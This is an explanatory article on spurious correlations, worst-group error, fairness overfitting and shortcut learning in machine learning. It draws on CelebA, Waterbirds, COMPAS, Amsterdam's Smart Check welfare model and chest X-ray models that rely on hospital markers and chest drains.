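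$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2\le a+\frac{b\,n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Among all the models that fit the training data perfectly, training in this setting leads to the one with the smallest weights. If the minority is small enough, that model relies on the spurious feature. Under the theorem's conditions its worst-group error is at least two thirds, whereas a model without the noise inputs can stay below a quarter. The proof requires the minority to be no more than one point in 2,001, so it establishes the mechanism for a very extreme imbalance and leaves more ordinary ones to the simulations.

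The theory also assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model might not rely on a core feature for another reason, for example because the accurate rule is more complicated. That would resemble the simplicity bias that Bell and Sagun studied.

### Why did discarding data work better than reweighting?

Reweighting multiplies the error on each minority example by a large number. This strongly affects training while the model still gets some of those examples wrong. Once the model fits every example, the errors are so close to zero that multiplying them by 100 makes little difference. Sagawa and colleagues show that, in the linear case, training with and without the weights leads to the same final model, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

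Subsampling instead removes examples at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. In the simulation, this would leave 150 points in each of the four groups, or 600 in total. The spurious rule would still be wrong about 300 of them, but the core rule would now be wrong about only 95, so a model that used the core feature would have fewer points to memorise.

On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the small reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.3 percent. With subsampling, making the model larger reduced both kinds of error.

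Subsampling discarded 96.6 percent of the CelebA training data and 95.4 percent of the Waterbirds data. On CelebA, it led to far fewer errors on blond men but more than doubled the average error, which was 4.6 percent for a large network trained in the ordinary way on all the data. Subsampling also requires developers to know each training example's group, and it leaves very little data to train on if the smallest group has only a few members.

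Strong regularisation is an alternative that keeps all the data. It stops a large model from fitting every example, so reweighting starts to work again. Sagawa and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group error in large reweighted models but raised average error. On CelebA, however, a small model still did best.

Many developers don't know the groups in their data, so they can balance only the labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that doing this by discarding data from the larger class can reduce worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, people who are not blond outnumber blond people by nearly six to one, so trimming the larger class keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data. In Waterbirds, land birds outnumber water birds by about three to one, but trimming them also removes most of the few land birds photographed on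 water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

When models were trained on all the data, with the rarer class shown more often or given more weight, worst-group accuracy collapsed over long training runs on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the small group within the rarer class, because each photo of a blond man appeared in training far more often than before. The best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments came from discarding part of the larger class, then showing the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference.

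Stopping training early also seemed to limit the collapse. But stopping too soon can harm a very small minority, as it did in Bachoc and colleagues' experiment, so a developer has to track error on held-out data for the group the model predicts worst.

### Does the pattern persist?

Recent networks trained from scratch can fail in the same way as those in the 2020 experiments. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained nine image networks in the ordinary way before comparing methods of correcting them. Eight of the training sets had 800 images, including eight from each minority group. Seven of the nine networks reached 100 percent training accuracy in every group. The table gives four of these nine results.

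| Task and spurious feature | Worst-group training accuracy | Overall test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair; gender | 100% | 80.3% | 38.2% |
| Smiling; how solid a watermark is | 100% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital of origin | 100% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles; their size | 49.4% | 84.5% | 48.1% |

In the first three rows, the training record shows no sign of the problem. The follicle network, however, did not memorise its minority examples, so checking its training accuracy by group would have revealed the problem. Ordinary validation, which checks a model on a small held-out sample during development, also did little to reveal it. The tissue network scored 99 percent on 200 validation images because only four of them came from minority groups.

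Delzer and Bender deliberately made the spurious correlations very strong in every dataset except the follicle images, which they used as they were. The results from the other datasets therefore show that complete memorisation can still hide a severe failure, but not how often this happens in practice.

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation inside a network trained on Waterbirds. They switched off up to three neurons, the small units that make up a network. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 percentage points for a minority group, but by no more than about 2 points for a majority group. Minority test accuracy stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the neurons stored particular training images and contributed little to a general rule. However, the network classified only 48 and 70 percent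 of the two minority groups' training images correctly, so it had not memorised them all.

*FairDropout* (2025) describes similar evidence from CelebA. Changing the network's prediction required switching off fewer neurons for a minority photograph than for a majority one. Removing the neurons that mattered most for a minority photograph also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than removing those that mattered most for photographs from other groups. One would expect both results if the network had stored each minority photograph separately.

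### Do pretrained and very large models change this?

Developers now often start with a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own task. This can reverse the effect of model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger models did not do worse on the worst group under ordinary training without reweighting. Size made little difference among models trained from scratch. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the largest pretrained ResNet had about 18 percent less worst-group error than the smallest.

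These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size did no harm under ordinary training. LaBonte and colleagues add that balancing the labels matters for pretrained models too. They fine-tuned models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 among those that did not. With unbalanced labels or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better on the worst group, or did worse.

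A larger pretrained model can still be far less accurate on the worst group than overall. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), the largest pretrained ResNet given ordinary training, ResNet-152, correctly classified 95.9 percent of CelebA photographs overall but only 47.4 percent in the worst group. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the figures were 89.3 and 24.6 percent. The slightly smaller ResNet-101 did a little better on the worst group in both datasets, but worse on Waterbirds. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* found no consistent benefit from size and recommends choosing a moderate size and putting the effort into the other training settings.

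Some very large models do a task without any training on it, so they have no task examples to memorise. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images to written descriptions, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. The tests included CelebA hair colour and UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car. Among models with the same training data and similar designs, the larger ones were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but their worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13.

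Overall accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 percent on ImageNet scored 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent on their worst group in UrbanCars. The amount and quality of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1 percent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but that claim is too strong because the two averages come from different sets of models.

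Scaling up language models can widen the gap between groups even while results improve for every group. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and tested how well they predicted written English from different countries. As computing power increased, errors fell for every variety of English. The gap with US English narrowed for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Countries with more English speakers online tended to gain more. This is a different problem from memorising a minority group's training examples, since the models kept improving on new text from every country.

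Held and colleagues traced the changing gaps to model size. Adding training data to a model of fixed size improved all the varieties together and barely changed their relative positions. This is consistent with the benefit of more data for image models, because Sarridis and colleagues measured the worst group's accuracy, while Held and colleagues measured each group's error relative to another's. If both groups' errors fall by a fifth, the worse-served group is better off, but the ratio between the two groups' errors stays the same.

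## Does fairness achieved in training hold for new people?

A developer who finds that a model treats groups unequally can often close the gap on the training data. One common method adds a penalty for the gap to the quantity that training minimises, which trades some accuracy for more equal treatment. But the system will make decisions about people who are not in the training data, and the gap can be larger for them, a problem called fairness overfitting.

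Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure this problem with the fairness generalisation error, the expected gap between groups on new data minus the gap on the training data. Suppose a bank's model approves 70 percent of each group in its training data, but 72 percent of new applicants from Group A and 64 percent from Group B. The gap has grown from zero to 8 percentage points.

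### Why does group size matter?

If the bank's records cover 950 people from Group A and 50 from Group B, changing the decision on one person moves Group A's approval rate by about 0.1 percentage points and Group B's by 2. A flexible model can therefore equalise the two rates by memorising a few people in Group B, but the gap comes back with new applicants.

For a model that gives each person a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1, Laakom and colleagues define the gap in a sample as

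$$\text{gap}=\left|\frac{1}{n_0+2}\sum_{\text{group }0}f(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_1+2}\sum_{\text{group }1}f(x_i)\right|$$

where *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> are the group sizes. This is the difference between the groups' average scores, except that the added 2s prevent division by zero when a group is empty. Replacing one person's record can change the gap by at most

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

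With 500 people in each group, the term is 0.004. With 950 in one group and 50 in the other, it is 0.020, five times as much, although the total is still 1,000. For a given total, the term is smallest when the groups are the same size.

The term is one part of an upper limit on the fairness generalisation error. In its simplest form, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^2\right]I}$$

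Here *n* is the size of the whole sample, and *I* measures how much the finished model reveals about the people it was fitted to. A model that had learned nothing specific to them would have an *I* of zero and no fairness overfitting. If *I* and the groups' proportions stay the same, quadrupling the number of records roughly halves the limit. The actual error may be far below the limit, so a limit five times as high does not mean the gap will grow five times as much.

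Equalising error rates is harder than equalising approval rates because it depends on the number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. If only 10 of the 50 people in Group B defaulted, the bank must estimate that group's false-negative rate from those 10 people.

### What did the experiments find?

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, warned readers to expect a model that meets a fairness requirement in training to miss it slightly on new data. In one test, using the COMPAS records, they limited how far any group's share of correctly identified reoffenders could exceed the overall share. A small neural network met the limit in training but exceeded it by 3.8 percentage points on new records. A network trained without the requirement exceeded it by 4.6 points, so the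 requirement helped very little.

In larger networks, a penalty on unequal errors can fail for the same reason as reweighting. Once the network fits nearly every training example, almost no error is left for the penalty to act on. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested this on CheXpert's chest X-rays in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a network scores an X-ray with a condition higher than one without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over five conditions.

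| Training method | Training images | About 44,700 held-out images | 234 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on unequal average loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Penalty on unequal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on unequal selection rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude from the last column that penalties can make a network less fair to new patients than ordinary training does. But that column is based on only 234 images, so a few difficult X-rays could change its results a lot. On the much larger held-out set, the gaps were tiny and the penalties hardly changed them, so it is safer to conclude that the penalties did little good.

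Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. The network was less accurate for women, so they trained it to separate women's faces from one another more strictly. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people the network had already seen, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of 1,000 people it had never seen.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained networks on the CelebA celebrity photographs and measured how much overall error and fairness worsened from training data to test data. They measured fairness by equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, and it worsened more than ten times as much as overall error. A developer who saw a small drop in accuracy on new data could easily make the mistake of assuming that fairness had worsened just as little.

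Laakom and colleagues returned to the COMPAS records with sex as the protected attribute. They compared ordinary training with three methods that penalise differences between groups, using training samples of different sizes. All four overfitted, most noticeably with few records. Some penalties slightly reduced the fairness generalisation error, but others increased it, sometimes to twice that of ordinary training. Even a penalty that increases this error may leave a smaller gap between groups on new people than ordinary training does, if it brings the training gap close enough to zero.

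### Closing one gap can widen another

When Cherepanova and colleagues penalised a network for unequal average loss between men and women, the gap between the sexes in detecting consolidation (lung tissue filling with fluid) fell from 0.088 to 0.016. But the differences between age groups grew, an effect researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Reducing the gap between men and women had shifted the network's boundary between "condition" and "no condition", which also changed the results for older and younger patients.

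The age result comes from the 234 test images, so it is weak evidence on its own. The face recognition network showed a similar effect on another dataset. The change meant to help women reduced accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for faces labelled Asian and by 2.6 points for those labelled Indian. The network was already least accurate on the Asian faces.

### When the new population is different

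So far, the new people have come from the same population as the training sample, and the gap has grown because the sample did not represent that population perfectly. Distribution shift, where the new people come from a different population, is a separate problem. If a bank trains a model in one city and uses it in another, a larger sample from the first city would reduce fairness overfitting but might not help at all in the second.

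Overfitting and shift require different tests. If the bank holds back a random tenth of its records from training, a larger gap on that tenth than on the rest points to overfitting. The bank cannot use those records to detect a shift, because they come from the same place and time as the rest. It needs records from the new city or from a later year. Yang and colleagues found, for instance, that medical imaging models made fair at one hospital did not reliably stay fair at others.

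It can be hard to tell which problem has occurred in a live system. The hiring company pymetrics constrained its models for fairness in training, yet they selected groups unevenly in use, and the cause remains unproven. The cause is also unproven in Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model, although the city published far more about its model than pymetrics did.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

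In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age.

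The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall evenly across groups, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to the methodology published by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

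To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and being labelled worth investigating, and the retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate.

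Lighthouse found that full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, did even worse relative to other applicants after the reweighting. The city's chosen measure did not cover this harm, and the city had not checked for it. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports that, in simulations, reweighting does the most harm to small groups in which the outcome is more common. Overall accuracy and comparisons of selection rates do not reveal this harm, so a developer has to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

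The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still includes the earlier claim that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

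Published accounts differ on how well the model worked. Lighthouse and its partners report that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse had the city's counts of right and wrong flags for each group, so its account is more detailed. But Lighthouse notes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

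The difference between men and women can reasonably be called "inconclusive." Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men. If the rate were 22 percent higher for women, the model would wrongly flag 26 more women than men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about one in 13 such pilots.

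If the reversal was real, fairness overfitting is only one possible explanation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients. Lighthouse suggests that this mismatch left the threshold too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people but not why the bias changed direction. The labels were also subjective. City staff decided whether a flag was correct in both the training data and the pilot, so a change in their judgements could have changed the measured bias even if the model's behaviour had stayed the same. The cause is even harder to establish because the city could not fully reproduce its split between training and test data when it reran the analysis for Lighthouse.

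Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed to end the project the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could continue only if it was certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and it was not. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year of testing. Others had opposed the project from the start. A council representing welfare recipients called for it to end in March 2022, and Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, argued that its usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

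Stopping the model did not remove the bias from welfare checks. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had shown were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, although the city did not treat it as one.

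### What helps, and how well?

Developers can enforce a fairness requirement on data not used to fit the model. Cotter and colleagues split the training records in two, using one half to determine the model's weights and the other only to determine how severely to penalise each violation of the requirement. Because the second step sets just a few numbers, it is much less prone to overfitting than training a whole network is.

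On the COMPAS records, the method reduced the fairness violation on new people from 3.8 to 0.4 percentage points. The model's overall error rose from 35.3 to 37.8 percent, partly because it had only half as many records to learn from. The method also helped on a census dataset and on crime rates in US communities, again with some loss of accuracy. It made almost no difference in a task of matching business listings.

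Held-out data gives much less protection when the whole network can adapt to it. Cherepanova and colleagues applied their penalties directly to held-out X-rays, and the gap between men and women did not shrink even on those images. Checking the same held-out data many times also makes it less reliable, because the developer gradually chooses a model that suits those people. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) shows how to add up the information each update or check takes from the data, and proves that a measured gap in selection rates carries over to the population as long as the total stays small. The result does not cover a population that has changed in arbitrary ways.

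Another option is to balance the groups during training. A network learns from small batches of records, and Laakom and colleagues drew half of each batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records, this cut the gap between the sexes on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one fairness method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. With only 250 records, where overfitting is worst, the first method's gap fell much less, from 0.056 to 0.042. A third method improved only slightly with any number of records. Balancing the batches shows the network the same few minority records more often without adding new ones.

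Deng and colleagues instead require larger margins for smaller groups. A margin is how far the score for the correct answer exceeds the next best score. If the network has to classify the few minority examples by a wide margin, a new person who differs slightly from them is more likely to be classified correctly. Their formula adjusts the number of examples of each answer for how they are divided between groups, and an answer with a sixteenth of the adjusted count gets twice the margin. They report better fairness on new data from several standard datasets. Cherepanova and colleagues tried a related idea, separating women's faces more strictly, but it widened the gap for people the network had not seen. The two methods differ in detail, but because their results conflict, a developer should test any such change on people who are not in the training data.

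Even with these methods, the gap needs to be measured again after launch. In Amsterdam, the live pilot revealed a warning sign that earlier checks had missed, and the city acted on it within months. But one round of measurement may not be enough for a small group. If a system selects about half of the applicants from each group, a gap measured on 950 people from one group and 50 from the other has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With ten times as many people in each group, the margin is still about 4.5 points.

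Repeated measurement lets those numbers build up and can show whether a gap lasts. Independent evidence of this kind is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, used five years of real decisions to track differences between groups over time and at each stage of recruitment. It found few comparable studies of systems that public bodies use.

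## Why do models learn shortcuts, and who is harmed?

A test on held-out data can expose overfitting, but a model can pass that test and still rely on spurious features instead of core ones, which is called shortcut learning. Many of the best-documented examples come from medicine, where the spurious feature may be a metal marker or a tube on an X-ray. Such a feature has no direct connection with race or sex, but a model's reliance on it can still harm one group more than another if the feature appears more or less often in that group's records.

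### What training rewards

Training lowers a model's error on past cases by giving weight to any input that helps, whether or not it has a causal link to the outcome. Suppose a model learns to recognise a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, from chest X-rays. The core feature is a faint line where the lung has come away from the chest wall. The standard treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The drain is a spurious feature because it shows only that a doctor has already treated the patient.

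A simple version of the model multiplies each input *x*<sub>j</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>j</sub> and converts the total into a probability *p*. With *y* equal to 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, each training step changes a weight by

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

where η is the size of the step. Nothing in this rule refers to causes. A weight grows if its input tends to be high wherever the prediction is too low.

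Suppose half the images show a collapsed lung. The drain input is 1 or −1 and matches the diagnosis in 90 percent of images. The lung-edge input always matches the diagnosis, but the edge is faint, so the input's values are only 0.3 and −0.3. The model starts by giving every image a 0.5 probability of showing a collapsed lung. The sum is then 0.4 for the drain and 0.15 for the lung edge. Since the lung-edge input is also smaller, the drain affects the predictions about nine times as much as the lung edge does after the first step.

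As the predictions improve on images where the drain gives the right answer, those images change the model less. The remaining 10 percent still push the model towards using the lung edge, and a linear model this simple would eventually stop relying on the drain. But developers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out images levels off, and a large network can memorise the exceptions instead, as in the experiments on blond hair.

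A core feature can also be harder to learn because it is more complicated than the spurious one. Bell and Sagun studied this effect, called simplicity bias. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, the answer depended on the brightness of a small red square, but the brightness of the background matched the answer in 98 percent of training images. The network correctly classified only 1.8 percent of new images from the group it did worst on. The network in their blond-hair task did much better on its worst group, perhaps because the spurious feature there was gender, which is more complicated and has to be inferred from many details of a face, but the two tasks also had different core features.

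The link between drains and collapsed lungs is real at the hospital that supplied the images, unlike the chance patterns that an overfitted model learns. The link therefore also holds in test images from that hospital, so the model passes the test.

### Hospital identity in pneumonia X-rays

The medical cases that made shortcuts widely known involve research models from about 2018 to 2021. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The records listed pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

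A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together ranked new images from both by pneumonia risk with an AUC of 0.931. Within each hospital its AUC was much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because the network could score well just by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied 80 percent of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs looked like, gave an AUC of 0.861.

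To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
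| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals, but it did no better on images from Indiana. The fall in the last column is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. Training and using a model at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers,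 which the researchers discovered only afterwards.

Pooling the data improved performance in Indiana, where the network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one hospital each. But a buyer might wrongly expect an AUC of 0.931 there.

### Image markers in COVID-19 detection

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way. They took positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore separated positive from negative patients.

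The network did well on new images from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models lost just as much, so the network's size was not the cause. Training on the Spanish images, where both the positive and negative cases came from one region, did not help either. That network also did well on its own sources and badly elsewhere.

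DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. This cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative image by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

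Cropping out the markers does not fully solve the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still learned to recognise the source of images that researchers had cropped to the lungs.

Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and either could be linked to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their network's performance. The network's loss of half its performance in Spain supports an upper limit of about half. They did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts, so it is uncertain how far below half the true share lies.

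### How chest drains can harm one group more

Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so a model that relies on them to detect collapsed lungs may do well at a new hospital and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues warned that such a model could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who does not yet have a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most images labelled as pneumothorax in its data contained a drain. Patients with drains had already been treated and were at much lower risk, and the model did far worse on patients without drains. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a network had an AUC of 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

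This leads the model to miss more patients in one group than another when one group gets treatment later. In the invented table below, doctors have treated most of Group A's patients by the time of the X-ray, but fewer than half of Group B's. In both groups, the model misses 5 percent of patients with drains and 40 percent of those without.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
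| Total | 100 | 100 |
| With a drain | 80 | 40 |
| Without a drain | 20 | 60 |
| Missed, with a drain | 4 | 2 |
| Missed, without a drain | 8 | 24 |
| False-negative rate | 12% | 26% |

The model misses three times as many untreated patients in Group B, although it has no information about anyone's group. An auditor who compared only patients without drains would find the same 40 percent miss rate in both groups and might overlook the disparity.

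Overall accuracy could also favour the wrong model. Suppose a second model ignores drains and misses 40 of the 200 patients, compared with 38 for the first model. It looks slightly worse, but it misses only 16 untreated patients instead of 32, and its false-negative rate is 20 percent in both groups.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a real difference of this kind between men and women. Earlier chest X-ray models had worked better for one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. The researchers trained networks on two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. The networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains in both sexes, whether or not the patient had the disease.

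Drains were also unevenly distributed between men and women. In the NIH data, 49.5 percent of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8 percent of women. In CheXpert, the rates among patients with a collapsed lung were almost equal, but 23.0 percent of men without one had a drain, compared with 14.7 percent of women. A network that relies on drains would therefore tend to miss collapsed lungs more often in women in the NIH data and raise more false alarms for men in CheXpert.

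Olesen and colleagues tested the networks on CheXpert patients with the usual mix of drains and found that AUC differed significantly between the sexes. The difference was no longer significant when they made drains equally common in men and women. This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though not necessarily all of it. The men and women may also have differed in their other illnesses, and the drain labels came partly from people without medical training.

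The same study suggests a similar shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses air. Among patients without the condition, heart-monitor wires appeared in 95 percent of the images that Olesen and colleagues checked from the network's worst-performing cluster and 10 percent of those from its best. Among patients with the condition, wires appeared in 50 percent of the images checked from the worst cluster and 99 percent of those from the best. A network that treated wires as a sign of disease would be expected to produce this pattern.

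Researchers were still studying the drain shortcut in 2026. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) recreates it with training data in which 75 percent of the positive images contain a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tests MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, for the same shortcut.

### Does it help to remove the spurious feature?

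Deleting a spurious feature to stop a model from relying on it can make predictions worse. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that this can happen even when the core features determine the outcome exactly and contain no noise. This happens because the training data do not determine how an overparameterised model handles anything that did not vary in them, and the spurious feature affects how the model handles it.

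In one example, the true outcome is twice the sum of three core inputs. The spurious feature equals the first input, plus twice the second, minus twice the third. The only training record has inputs of 1, 0 and 0, so its spurious feature is 1 and its outcome is 2. Many sets of weights fit this record, and training picks the set with the smallest weights overall.

Without the spurious feature, the model gives the three inputs weights of 2, 0 and 0. With it, the smallest solution puts a weight of 1 on the first input and 1 on the spurious feature. The spurious feature is a mixture of the three inputs, so this is equivalent to weights of 2, 2 and −2 on those inputs. The true weights are 2, 2 and 2.

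For a person with inputs of 0, 1 and 0, the model with the spurious feature correctly predicts 2, while the model without it predicts 0. For a person with inputs of 0, 0 and 1, the model with the feature predicts −2, while the model without it predicts 0, which is closer to the true value of 2. Deleting the feature therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in the second input and helps a group whose members differ mainly in the third. The paper's discussion of this example swaps the two groups, but its weights give the result described here.

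In general, the model gives the spurious feature a weight of

$$w=\frac{\theta^{\top}\Pi\beta}{1+\beta^{\top}\Pi\beta}$$

where θ holds the true weights, β holds the weights that produce the spurious feature, and Π keeps only the combinations of inputs that occurred in training. In the example this is 2/(1 + 1), or 1. The feature helps a group if θ and β are related in the same way among the inputs that did not vary in training but do vary in that group, provided *w* is not too large.

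Deleting a spurious feature is not guaranteed to help, even when the data are balanced so that every outcome is equally common with every value of the feature. The weight also depends on how the outcome and the feature relate to the other inputs. Khani and Liang proved that, even with balanced data, deletion can raise a model's error on one set of new people and lower it on another. The proof does not show how often either happens.

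They also trained a small network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version received a separate input for whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
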